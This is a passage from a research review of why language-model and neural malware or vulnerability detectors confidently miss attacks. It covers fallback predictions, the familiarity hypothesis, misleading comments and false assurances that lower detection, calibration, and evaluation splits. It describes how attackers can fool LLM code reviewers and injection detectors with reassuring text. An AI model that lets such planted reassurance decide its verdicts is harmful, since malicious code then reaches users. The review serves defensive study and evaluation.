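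The experiments tested for this drift toward a constant answer using eight training datasets and nine kinds of shift. For example, networks trained on photographs of objects received sketches of the same objects, and a network trained on pictures of skin lesions received pictures of patients from other countries. For each shift, a simple separate classifier measured how easy it was to tell the new inputs apart from the training data. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions were, on average, to the constant answer. Because this trend is an average, the network can still make confident mistakes on some of the inputs.

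Only one of the nine shifts involved text. DistilBERT, a small language model, rated Amazon reviews written by users who weren't in its training data. To make this shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the model got wrong. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice alone could have moved the predictions towards the constant answer. The evidence is therefore much weaker for text than for images.

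The researchers report two exceptions. When they altered images of digits to cause errors, the predictions were further from the constant answer than those for ordinary test images, and the representations grew instead of shrinking. A network that estimates people's ages from photographs gave higher ages as the researchers added more speckled noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Both kinds of input were unfamiliar but strongly activated features that the networks had learned. Malware that imitates trusted software may also strongly activate features that a model has learned.

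### Two routes to a confident "benign"

The two results are compatible because they concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues' theorem is about inputs multiplied by increasingly large numbers, while Kang and colleagues mostly tested images of normal brightness that were blurred, sketched or otherwise changed. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by $\alpha$ multiplies every score by $\alpha$. A signal that shrinks to almost zero for an input of normal size can therefore still grow without limit as $\alpha$ increases.

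Hein and colleagues found both patterns in the same networks. The table gives the average confidence of the four networks they trained normally.

| Input | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own test images | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Other image collections | 0.49–0.82 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.53–0.59 |
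| Random noise | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Test images altered to cause errors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four networks were less confident on most unfamiliar images than on their own test images, which agrees with Kang and colleagues. But the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on other image collections was still at least 0.74, far above the probability of 0.10 that the constant answer gives each of the ten classes. A threshold that accepted 95% of its own test images would also have accepted 67% to 78% of the images from those collections. When the images were deliberately altered, confidence rose to almost 100%.

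A malware detector could produce a confident false negative in two ways. If an attack strongly activates features that the detector associates with harmless software, the benign score can far exceed the malicious score, even if the attack is unusual in other respects. If the attack activates hardly any features, the detector may default to the label frequencies in its training data, and answer "benign" with probability 0.95 if 95% of its training examples were benign. Balancing the training labels would lower that probability, but it wouldn't help with an attack that activates the features associated with harmless software.

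Neither mechanism inherently favours "benign". A network can assign equally high confidence to "malicious" when an input activates features associated with attacks, and the fallback is confidently benign only if benign labels dominate the training data.

### What a fine-tuned language model falls back on

Label shares are harder to interpret for a language model, because fine-tuning builds on its general training. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that the fallback is determined by the fine-tuning examples that the model's general training had not prepared it for.

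When a fine-tuning question concerns something covered in general training, the model already has associations that help it learn the right answer. When it has none, it can still reduce its loss by learning which answers tend to go with unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess". If $g$ is a single set of answer probabilities that the model uses for every unfamiliar question, the best one is

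$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{i \in U} \mathcal{L}(g, s_i)$$

This is the same idea as the optimal constant solution, except that the sum covers only $U$, the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. The symbol $s_i$ stands for the training signal, such as a target answer or a reward.

They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and short factual questions from TriviaQA. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before fine-tuning.

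In an experiment on MMLU, a language model was fine-tuned separately on two versions of the data. The target answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in the first version, and were half B and half C in the second. Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became more unfamiliar, the first model's predictions approached equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

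A model fine-tuned on TriviaQA with the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. Another model, fine-tuned with "I don't know" as the answer to the unfamiliar questions, increasingly gave that answer instead. A third model's data had the same number of "I don't know" answers, but they were not matched to unfamiliar questions. This model gave that answer equally often whether or not a test question was familiar. So the models' responses to unfamiliar questions depended on which training questions had "I don't know" as their answer, not just on how many did.

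Kang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of target answers. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one −3. Abstaining earned −3 under one scheme and 0 under the other. A blind guess among four options earns, on average,

$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

which is better than −3 but worse than 0. On unfamiliar questions, the model trained under the harsher scheme increasingly guessed, and the one trained under the milder scheme increasingly abstained. In general, an answer with a probability $p$ of being right earns $5p - 3$ points. If abstaining earns 0, answering is worthwhile only when $p$ is above 0.6. If abstaining costs as much as being wrong, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

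The closest test to a security verdict used models that judge whether someone else's answer is correct. In both fine-tuning datasets, half of the familiar answers were correct, but the unfamiliar answers were all correct in one dataset and all wrong in the other. On unfamiliar test answers, the model trained on the first dataset drifted towards "correct" and the other towards "incorrect", whether or not the answers were correct.

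If verdicts on software work in the same way, a model fine-tuned on equal numbers of malicious and benign packages may still favor one verdict for unfamiliar packages. For example, a fine-tuning set could contain 1,000 packages, half of them malicious, with 100 that are unlike anything the model learned about in its general training. If 90 of those 100 are harmless, the model's default guess for an unfamiliar package would be "benign" with probability 0.90. If 90 are malicious instead, it would be "malicious" with the same probability.

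Such a bias can arise unintentionally. Kang and colleagues trained a judge based on Llama 2 to score the accuracy of biographies and plot summaries, using texts by GPT-3.5 as examples. Some of these examples contained correct facts that Llama 2 could not check. On unfamiliar subjects, the judge greatly overrated the accuracy of new texts. A judge trained on Llama 2's own texts did not, presumably because its training examples on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong and had low scores.

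Judging code differs from answering trivia, though, because a package contains much of the evidence about itself, while the answer to a trivia question has to be in the model's memory. A model may therefore be able to work through code unlike any it has processed before. Kang and colleagues also describe only entirely unfamiliar inputs and leave partly familiar ones as an open question. Most new malware is probably partly familiar, since it reuses common programming languages and libraries. Kang and colleagues' controlled tests used a single 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for one narrow task at a time, while a current chatbot is fine-tuned on many tasks at once.

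A fallback could explain why Llama 3.1 gave Rizzo and Ropek the verdict "benign, 0.95" five times in a row, but it could equally explain why most models flagged nearly all the safe code in AWS's benchmark. Because the explanation fits opposite results, testing it requires predicting in advance which verdict a model will fall back on. To do that, outsiders would have to know which unfamiliar examples the fine-tuning data contained and how the developers labelled them, and they don't have this information for commercial models.

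### Why a new sign of attack may count for nothing

Researchers have also studied how image classifiers recognise that an object is of a new kind. A standard method treats an image as novel if the network's highest raw score for any known class is low. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that this works mainly because the image lacks familiar features, not because the network detects new ones.

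Researchers trained a network on six classes of image. Pictures from those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while pictures from four new classes strongly activated about six. In a further experiment, they blurred the objects in pictures to find out which features depended on the object rather than the background. When they then showed the network new kinds of object, the loss of activity in features that normally support a known class accounted for almost all the variation in the novelty scores.

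They also tested three predictions of the hypothesis. If only familiar features matter, the highest class score should detect new objects better than a method that measures distance using all the features. It did on all five test sets. On CIFAR-10, for example, its AUROC was 0.88, against 0.60 for the distance method. Hiding a familiar object should make it look new, and blurring familiar objects did lower the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. A network with more features should detect new objects better, and training on 80 extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89.

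One consequence, which Dietterich and Guyer point out but didn't test, is that a new object goes undetected if the picture also contains a familiar one. The familiar object activates its usual features, so the highest score stays high.

Later work supports parts of this account and qualifies others. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, found that image detectors that rely on familiar features consistently miss anomalies made up of new ones. They added a score for the part of an image that the network's computation leaves unexplained, and this cut misses by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks. The average gain was small, however. Across eight benchmarks, the mean AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.939 for the best earlier method. (These means are calculated from the individual scores, because the printed average doesn't match them.)

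In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) found that a network's last layer discards some of the evidence that an input is novel. This layer scores a class by multiplying each feature by a weight, and weights near zero suppress features that the class doesn't normally use, including unexpected ones. For one class, the average score was 8.96 for real members and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network most confidently put in that class. A new score that included the suppressed features separated the two groups more clearly, at 0.65 and 0.37. Because these unknown images were the most confident mistakes, unknown images in general would score lower than 8.14. Rabinowitz and colleagues also note that studies disagree on whether unknown images have smaller or larger representations than known ones, and they see no consistent pattern. The shrinking signal that Kang and colleagues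 measured in 2023 may therefore not be a general rule.

Overconfidence can be worse when a new input resembles the training data. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) describes a "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently mistakes a new category for a known one because the two are similar.

A hypothetical detector illustrates what the familiarity hypothesis would mean for malware. 95% of its training labels are benign, so "benign" starts with a lead of 2.94 points, which the softmax converts to a probability of 0.95. Ordinary package features, such as documentation and common library calls, add 3 points to this lead. A known sign of attack subtracts 8 points, but a new method of attack leaves the lead unchanged because the detector has no feature that responds to it.

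| What the package contains | Lead of "benign" | Probability of "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the detector recognises | 2.94 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary code | 5.94 | 0.997 |
| Ordinary code and a known sign of attack | −2.06 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary code and a new method of attack | 5.94 | 0.997 |

The new attack gets the same verdict as the harmless code around it. The detector is also more confident than it would be about an unrecognisable input, so a check for low confidence wouldn't catch the attack. This could be why ProtectAI-v2 scored the same injections so much lower in Biswas's coherent, harmless text than in meaningless padding. That experiment didn't examine the detector's internal features, so this explanation is only plausible.

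The last row of the table is probably too pessimistic for large language models in many cases. Their general training covers far more than any malware collection, and Dietterich and Guyer's result with 80 extra classes suggests that this breadth helps. A package that steals passwords by a new method still has to access them, and the model may well have learned to associate that with attacks. The risk is greatest when harmless programs do the same thing for good reasons, such as the system-monitoring tool that Rizzo and Ropek's credential stealer claimed to be.

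## Why do models explain an attack away and sound certain?

Claude Haiku 4.5 made two separate mistakes when it passed Panther's credential stealer as benign. It gave an innocent explanation for the program's behaviour, and it assigned that explanation a confidence of 0.92. The best experiments on the first mistake come from code review, where models look for vulnerabilities rather than malware. Researchers can keep the code fixed, change only the accompanying description, and count how many verdicts change.

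### The same code with a different description

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 harmless counterparts. They varied the stated author, the wording of the task and the reported result of an earlier check, each in a reassuring and an alarming version. They measured the effect as the gap in detection rate between the two versions, divided by the detection rate under a neutral prompt. Across all models and three programming languages, this relative gap averaged 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the earlier result and 18.4% for the author.

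Some individual gaps were much larger. Llama 3.3's detection rate for C and C++ flaws was 41 percentage points lower with a prompt in which an automated analysis had marked the code "safe" rather than "vulnerable". For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the difference was 28 points. GPT-5.2's rate was nine points higher with "safe".

Shahriar and colleagues provide evidence on whether wording alone can shift verdicts when neither prompt demands proof of an exploit, which AWS's two prompts left unclear. Models found about 20 points more flaws when asked to find violations of secure coding guidelines than when asked to verify that the code followed them. The researchers acknowledge that these are slightly different tasks, but they also kept the task the same and added a sentence about the consequences of the verdict. A sentence about the benefits of recognising safe code lowered detection by an average of 25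 points compared with the neutral prompt, while one about the damage from missed flaws made almost no difference.

False alarms rose and fell with detections almost one for one. The descriptions therefore changed how readily the models flagged code but did not make them better at telling flawed code from safe code.

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found the same thing with a more direct cue in *When AI Agrees Too Much*. They gave six models 247 vulnerable files and 250 repaired ones, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt asserting that the file was free of a particular type of flaw.

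| Model | Neutral: flaws detected | Neutral: false alarms | "No flaw": flaws detected | "No flaw": false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

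GPT-4o-mini flagged nearly every file under the neutral prompt and hardly any under the reassuring one, so its verdict depended almost entirely on the prompt. The other models changed less, and Opus 4.5's detection rate fell by only seven points. The average $d'$, calculated from the table, was about 0.2 under the neutral prompt and 0.4 under the reassuring one. The models were poor at telling flawed files from repaired ones under both prompts, and the reassurance didn't make them worse at it. The false-alarm figures are somewhat too high, because about a quarter of the flags that Alexopoulos and colleagues checked by hand pointed to real, unrelated bugs.

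In both studies the reassurance came from the prompt's writer, and there is some reason for a model to rely on its operator's statements. An attacker often controls only the material being judged, such as variable names and comments. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several studies found detection gets worse when researchers rename variables or reorder code without changing what it does.

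The evidence on comments is mixed. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, wrote 100 vulnerable code samples and tested eight models on them with and without misleading comments, such as claims that a security team had approved the code. Detection changed by −5% to +4%, with no statistically significant differences, but 100 samples are too few to rule out an effect of a few points. The flaws were also plain enough for conventional analysis tools to find, and Shahriar and colleagues found that descriptions had less influence on flaws with obvious signs. Changing the author, for example, moved detection by an average of 9 points for those flaws and 17 points for flaws that required reasoning about what the program does.

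Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) is closer to malware detection. The company took 100 scripts from its hosting customers that it had confirmed as malicious or abusive, and added comments claiming they were harmless. A moderate number of comments cut one smaller model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, while the rates of the three most capable models stayed level or rose by up to five points. Very large numbers of comments made most models more suspicious. The test included no harmless scripts, so the rises could mean that the models had become more likely to flag any script.

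Cloudflare also reports that detection was lowest when the comments made up a tiny share of the file. It concludes that subtle reassurance works best, but the low detection could be due to file size instead, because a tiny share usually means a large file. Even before Cloudflare added any comments, the models caught nearly all the scripts under 500 KB but only 18% of those over 3 MB.

### Reassurance that ends the search

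*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found that false reassurance and false warnings about code are not equally effective when the model can check the claim. This suggests that descriptions do more than change how readily a model flags code. Liu and Gao wrote a program that notes which safety checks protect each risky operation in a function and which are missing. Models then judged the function with either true notes or false ones about the same operations. False reassurance claimed that a missing check was present, and a false warning claimed that an existing check was missing. A model could refute either by reading the function.

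DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of 83 vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances. Liu and Gao tested seven more models, and four lost between 13 and 19 points. False alarms about repaired functions didn't significantly lower accuracy for any of the study's 11 model configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 67% to 79%, because the alarm directed the model to the operation, where it found the check.

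Deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its written answers to false alarms but in only 28% of those to false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it, in separate requests, to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually tell that an assurance was false, but it often seems not to have checked during the review.

The effect varies from sample to sample. On a new set of functions, deepseek-chat lost only six points to false assurances, which could be chance. Alibaba's qwen-plus seemed unaffected in the first set but lost 11 points in the second. When Liu and Gao pooled all their data, each model had lost eight points.

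For malware, the nearest equivalent to these notes is the material that accompanies a file, such as documentation explaining its network connections or a clean scanner report. If a model treats this material as it treated Liu and Gao's assurances, it will stop examining the operations the material explains. Nobody has run the matched experiment on malicious packages.

### What a clean search is worth

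A model that has searched a file without finding any known sign of attack may conclude that there is no attack. How far the search supports this conclusion depends on how likely it was to find an attack of that kind. Let $\pi$ be the probability of an attack before the search and $r$ the chance that the search detects an attack if there is one. If the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

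$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 packages are attacks and that a search never flags a harmless package. If the search detects 90% of the attacks, it misses 10, so 10 of the 910 clean results are attacks, or 1.1%. If it detects only 10%, it misses 90, so 90 of the 990 clean results are attacks, or 9.1%, which is only slightly lower than the 10% rate before the search.

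The two searches can produce identical, truthful reports that they found nothing. Which of the two figures applies depends on the model's detection rate for that kind of attack, and the model has little evidence of that rate when the kind is unfamiliar.

New attacks also accumulate among the files that pass. If half of the 100 attacks are familiar and the search detects 90% of those but only 10% of the new ones, it misses five familiar attacks and 45 new ones. Attacks then make up 5.3% of the files that pass, and nine in ten of those attacks are new.

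A more orderly search can even make the inference worse. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs of functions, each with a flawed and a repaired version, deepseek-chat judged both versions correctly in ten pairs when it simply reasoned step by step. When Liu and Gao turned their notes into a checklist, it got only five or six pairs right, because it called more functions safe after working through the list. The test used one model and a small sample, but the error is easy to understand, since completing a checklist rules out only the dangers on it.

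### Stated confidence that never changes

In Panther's test, Llama 3.1 stated a confidence of 0.95 for all five malicious packages and Mistral Small 3 stated 0.85 for all five. A number is evidence only if it is more likely to appear in one situation than in another. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid c)}{P(\text{right} \mid c)} = \frac{P(c \mid \text{wrong})}{P(c \mid \text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}$$

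where $c$ is the stated confidence. If a model writes 0.95 whether it is right or wrong, the first fraction on the right-hand side equals one, and reading the number leaves the odds where they were. Five malicious packages can't show whether Llama would have written something else for a harmless one, but they give no sign that its number responds to the evidence.

Models probably write 0.95 because it is a plausible number to put after a firm verdict. Hinrichs, Iannone and Scandariato (2025), in *Beyond prompting*, found something similar in the wording of answers, which sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong. They asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 about 154 Java functions, half of them vulnerable, using 40 prompts and repeating each request ten times. Both models are now several generations old.

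Token probability at least comes from the calculation that selects the verdict, but the descriptions that mislead the model also affect this probability. Shahriar and colleagues repeated part of their experiment at temperature zero, where the verdict can change only if the most probable word changes. The descriptions had almost the same effect as before, so they must have changed the token probabilities.

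Agreement between repeated answers helps only if the answers fail for different reasons. In the example of the weak search, if ten independent searches all found nothing, the probability of an attack would fall from 9.1% to 3.7%. If all ten lacked the same piece of knowledge, it would stay at 9.1%. Hinrichs and colleagues got more reliable results from a majority vote over their ten answers, which suggests that some of the errors were inconsistent.

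### Confidence in code that the model wrote

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, collected several kinds of model confidence. They studied code that the models wrote themselves, so their study is only indirect evidence about how models judge other people's files. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote 36,000 programs for 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. Automated tests then checked whether each program worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded.

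Siddiq and colleagues used token probabilities where the provider made them available. They also asked each model to state the probability that its program was secure, once directly and once after listing possible vulnerabilities. The fourth measure was the share of a model's 20 programs for a task that passed the tests. They call this share perfectly calibrated for the task as a whole, which is true by construction because it is calculated from the test results. For the same reason, it can't help anyone decide whether to trust a program before testing it.

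All three models were overconfident, though less so about security than about whether the programs worked. Calibration was worse on tasks set in larger projects with many files. Changes to the prompt, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, helped little.

Some of the overconfidence about security may come from the scoring. The prompt asked the model to assume that its program worked, but the researchers counted every program that didn't work as insecure. A model could therefore answer the question correctly and still look overconfident.

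### Grading that rewards a guess

A model could avoid both a wrong verdict and false certainty by saying it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common benchmarks discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average. Guessing therefore never scores lower on average than abstaining, so developers who choose models by benchmark score end up favouring models that guess.

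They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and answering pays only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Kang and colleagues' experiments with rewards for multiple-choice answers, in which a milder score for abstaining made the model abstain more, show that training can respond to such incentives.

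Researchers often grade security verdicts in the way Kalai and colleagues criticise. Liu and Gao, for example, counted an answer without a verdict as wrong. Hinrichs and colleagues go further and suggest recording ambiguous answers as "Not Vulnerable", because this suits developers better. Under that rule, a model that expresses doubt about a flawed function is counted as having passed it as safe.

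The argument only partly explains confident misses. It explains why a model answers instead of abstaining, but not why it sounds certain. Ordinary accuracy scoring ignores stated confidence, so a model would lose nothing by guessing "benign" and stating a confidence of 0.55. The argument also doesn't predict whether the model will guess "benign" or "attack" unless the test contains mostly one kind of input. Developers can reward abstention in training regardless of how public benchmarks score it, and outsiders can't tell how much they do. Harsh penalties for wrong answers also lead a model that underestimates its own accuracy to abstain on inputs it would have judged correctly.

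Models in the code studies rarely chose to abstain, partly because the prompts asked for one of two verdicts. Llama 2 often gave no direct classification in Hinrichs and colleagues' study, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 gave no verdict in 24 of 369 answers in Liu and Gao's study. When Cloudflare filled scripts with reassuring comments, some of the most capable models returned garbled text or refused to answer. These responses look mostly like failures to follow the format, and they don't show how often a current model would choose "inconclusive" if the prompt offered it.

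### Longer reasoning

Extra reasoning helps when a task requires working something out or searching a large input. In Liu and Gao's preliminary tests, deepseek-chat correctly predicted the output of short Python programs 88% of the time when it answered directly and 98% when it reasoned step by step. GPT-5.2-Codex found far more of Quesma's hidden backdoors at its highest reasoning setting.

It did much less for judging whether a short function was vulnerable. Without notes, deepseek-chat called 36% of the functions vulnerable and found 45% of the flawed ones. With its reasoning mode on, the same model called 69% vulnerable and found 78% of the flawed ones, but it cleared only 36% of the repaired ones. These figures give a $d'$ of about 0.5 without reasoning and 0.4 with it, so reasoning made the model flag more functions without making it better at telling flawed ones from repaired ones.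 This doesn't support the idea that models generally reason their way to "benign", although the model ran only at a low reasoning setting.

The reasoning mode also did not reliably protect against false assurances. It seemed to protect the smaller DeepSeek model, but a larger one, also with reasoning, found 97% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 83% when given false assurances. That test covered only 29 functions, so chance could explain the drop.

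A longer answer can argue more convincingly for a wrong verdict without containing a false statement, and a reviewer who checks such an answer line by line will find nothing to correct. Liu and Gao checked 337 of deepseek-chat's statements about the structure of Python programs and found no errors. When the model reviewed code for vulnerabilities, its statements about individual lines were also almost always right, and its mistakes were in what it left out and how it weighed the rest. Haiku made the same kind of mistake when it defended the credential stealer, correctly describing the installation script as standard.

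A model's statements about longer files are less reliable. Alexopoulos and colleagues used files with a median length of 707 lines, and 39% of the false alarms they examined involved a factual mistake about what the code did.

### Does the written explanation give the real reason?

Models often give the wrong explanation even when their verdict is correct. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared the models' explanations with the actual repairs. Under the neutral prompt, the models cited an unrelated problem in between 46% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 71% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of their correct detections.

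Shahriar and colleagues looked at nine flawed pieces of code that GPT-5.2 called safe under a neutral prompt and again when the prompt named a junior developer as the author. It flagged all nine when the prompt named a senior security engineer instead. Its explanations identified the real flaw in two cases, were partly right in two and were wrong in five. In one, it warned of a pointer problem that didn't exist and didn't mention the author, although only the author's description had changed. The researchers limited explanations to ten words, which left little room for a full account. GPT-5.2 also responded inconsistently to the author's description in repeated runs, so chance may have caused some of the changes in verdict.

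Explanations can still be useful. In Liu and Gao's first set of functions, qwen-plus disputed a false assurance in 37 answers, and 35 of those ended in the correct verdict. An explanation is a good sign that the model has checked a reassuring claim if it quotes the code to contradict that claim, but not if it only repeats it.

A tester can find out more directly what caused a verdict by changing one piece of evidence and asking the model again, as these experiments did. Another approach is to build the system so that the explanation determines the verdict. In *MARS* (2026), a malware-analysis system, a language model extracts claims from the evidence about a file, and a fixed scoring rule turns those claims into a verdict. A reader can then trace the verdict to particular claims, but if the model doesn't extract the claim that matters, the rule can't score it.

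## How can an evaluator tell whether a test input is new to the model?

When a model misses an attack, the miss is evidence about how it handles unfamiliar attacks only if that attack was new to it. This is uncertain for several of the tests described so far, such as Toda and Mori's test on publicly catalogued malware. Outsiders can't search a commercial model's training data, so they can only design the test to make overlap with that data unlikely, then estimate how much overlap remains.

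### Why a random split overstates performance

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle the labelled examples, train on most of them and test on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation, the evaluator divides the examples into five parts and uses each part once as the test set. The split keeps the test files out of the training data, but not their close relatives. Suppose a malware family has five samples, and each has an 80% chance of landing in the training set. A sample in the test set then has at least one relative in the training set with probability $1 - 0.2^4$, or 99.8%. A sample from a family that first appears after the detector goes into use has no relatives in the training set.

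In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect for malicious prompts. The study combined 18 public datasets into a set of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a hidden password. Fomin ran each prompt through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the model's activations, the 4,096 numbers that the last layer computes at the end of the user's message. Fomin then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones using those numbers.

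Fomin tested the probe by ordinary cross-validation and by leave-one-dataset-out testing, which holds each dataset out of training in turn and tests the probe on it. The AUC fell from 0.996 with cross-validation to 0.912 with leave-one-dataset-out testing. Three other models showed the same pattern.

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
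| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The gaps are Fomin's. The rounded scores for the smallest model would give 16.9.)

Results for single datasets varied far more. The Llama probe caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections aimed at tool-using agents, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Some of these failures may come from the threshold, which Fomin fixed at 0.5 although the best value varied widely across held-out datasets. The AUC may be affected too, because it pools scores from separately trained probes whose scales may not match. The 8.4-point drop may therefore overstate how much worse each probe became at ranking attacks above harmless prompts.

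A probe can score well under cross-validation by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so for those eleven the dataset determines the label. A separate classifier identified the correct dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a substantial share of both kinds of prompt when Fomin held the dataset out.

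To find out which signals depended on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that ideally each represent one concept. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, then the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma, the two models with a suitable autoencoder. The share changes with the cut-off, from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

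Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features supplied the same information.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap. The best, which set the shortcut features to zero on Gemma, raised accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.7 points. Training the classifier so that its internal signals didn't reveal the dataset gained 0.4 points, but the results were unstable. Reweighting datasets or attack categories lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, and balancing the labels had no effect. Deleting the 16 activation directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The signals that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that identify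 an attack, which is plausible because a collection of email injections is recognisable partly by its injections.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing also has limitations. If two datasets are similar, holding out only one leaves similar examples in the probe's training data. When Fomin held out both collections of harmful requests together, detection of those requests fell from 71% to 45%. Holding out a dataset also makes it new only to the probe. Llama's general training may have included any of these public collections, so the test can't measure how Llama handles a prompt unlike anything in its own training data.

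### Splitting by date

For malware, the standard remedy is to train on older files and test on newer ones. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) did this with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malware. Under a random split, the detectors Drebin and MaMaDroid had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. The dated split also left less data for training, which may explain part of the drop.

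They set three constraints for a realistic test:

1. Every training file is older than every test file. In symbols, $\text{time}(s_i) < \text{time}(s_j)$ for each training file $s_i$ and test file $s_j$.
2. Within each test period, the harmless and malicious files come from the same dates. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions they call.
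3. The share of malware in the test set is close to the real share, which they put at about 10% for Android apps.

They also proposed a summary score, the area under time. If $f(x_k)$ is a detector's score in test month $k$ and there are $N$ months, then

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f(x_k)+f(x_{k+1})}{2}$$

By this measure, a neural network scored 0.64, ahead of Drebin at 0.58 and MaMaDroid at 0.32. MaMaDroid would have ranked first on the originally published scores, with an F1 of up to 0.99 on a test set that was 86% malware. Bad splits can therefore change which detector looks best.

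The constraints are necessary but don't guarantee comparable results. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested five detectors on two Android datasets that satisfy all the constraints and cover the same years. The detectors consistently scored higher on one dataset than on the other. Among other differences, one dataset counts an app as malicious when 15 antivirus engines flag it, and the other when four do. The stricter rule may select malware that is easier to detect.

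Studies also differ in the kind of date they use. A date stored inside an app is easy to forge, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. The date on which VirusTotal first received a file is harder to fake, but it can be long after the file's release. For malware published on Google Play in 2022 and 2023, Chow and colleagues found that VirusTotal's dates matched the publication dates barely better than random dates would. They recommend using publication dates, but many Windows programs don't have them.

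### The knowledge cutoff as a second date

A conventional detector learns only from the examples its developers give it, so one date is enough. A language model also has a knowledge cutoff. If $T_c$ is that cutoff and $T_f$ is the date of the newest example used for fine-tuning, for the prompt or for setting a threshold, the first constraint becomes

$$\text{time}(s) > \max(T_c, T_f)$$

for every test file $s$. The relevant time is when anything about the attack first became public, because a model can learn from a security company's write-up without processing the file.

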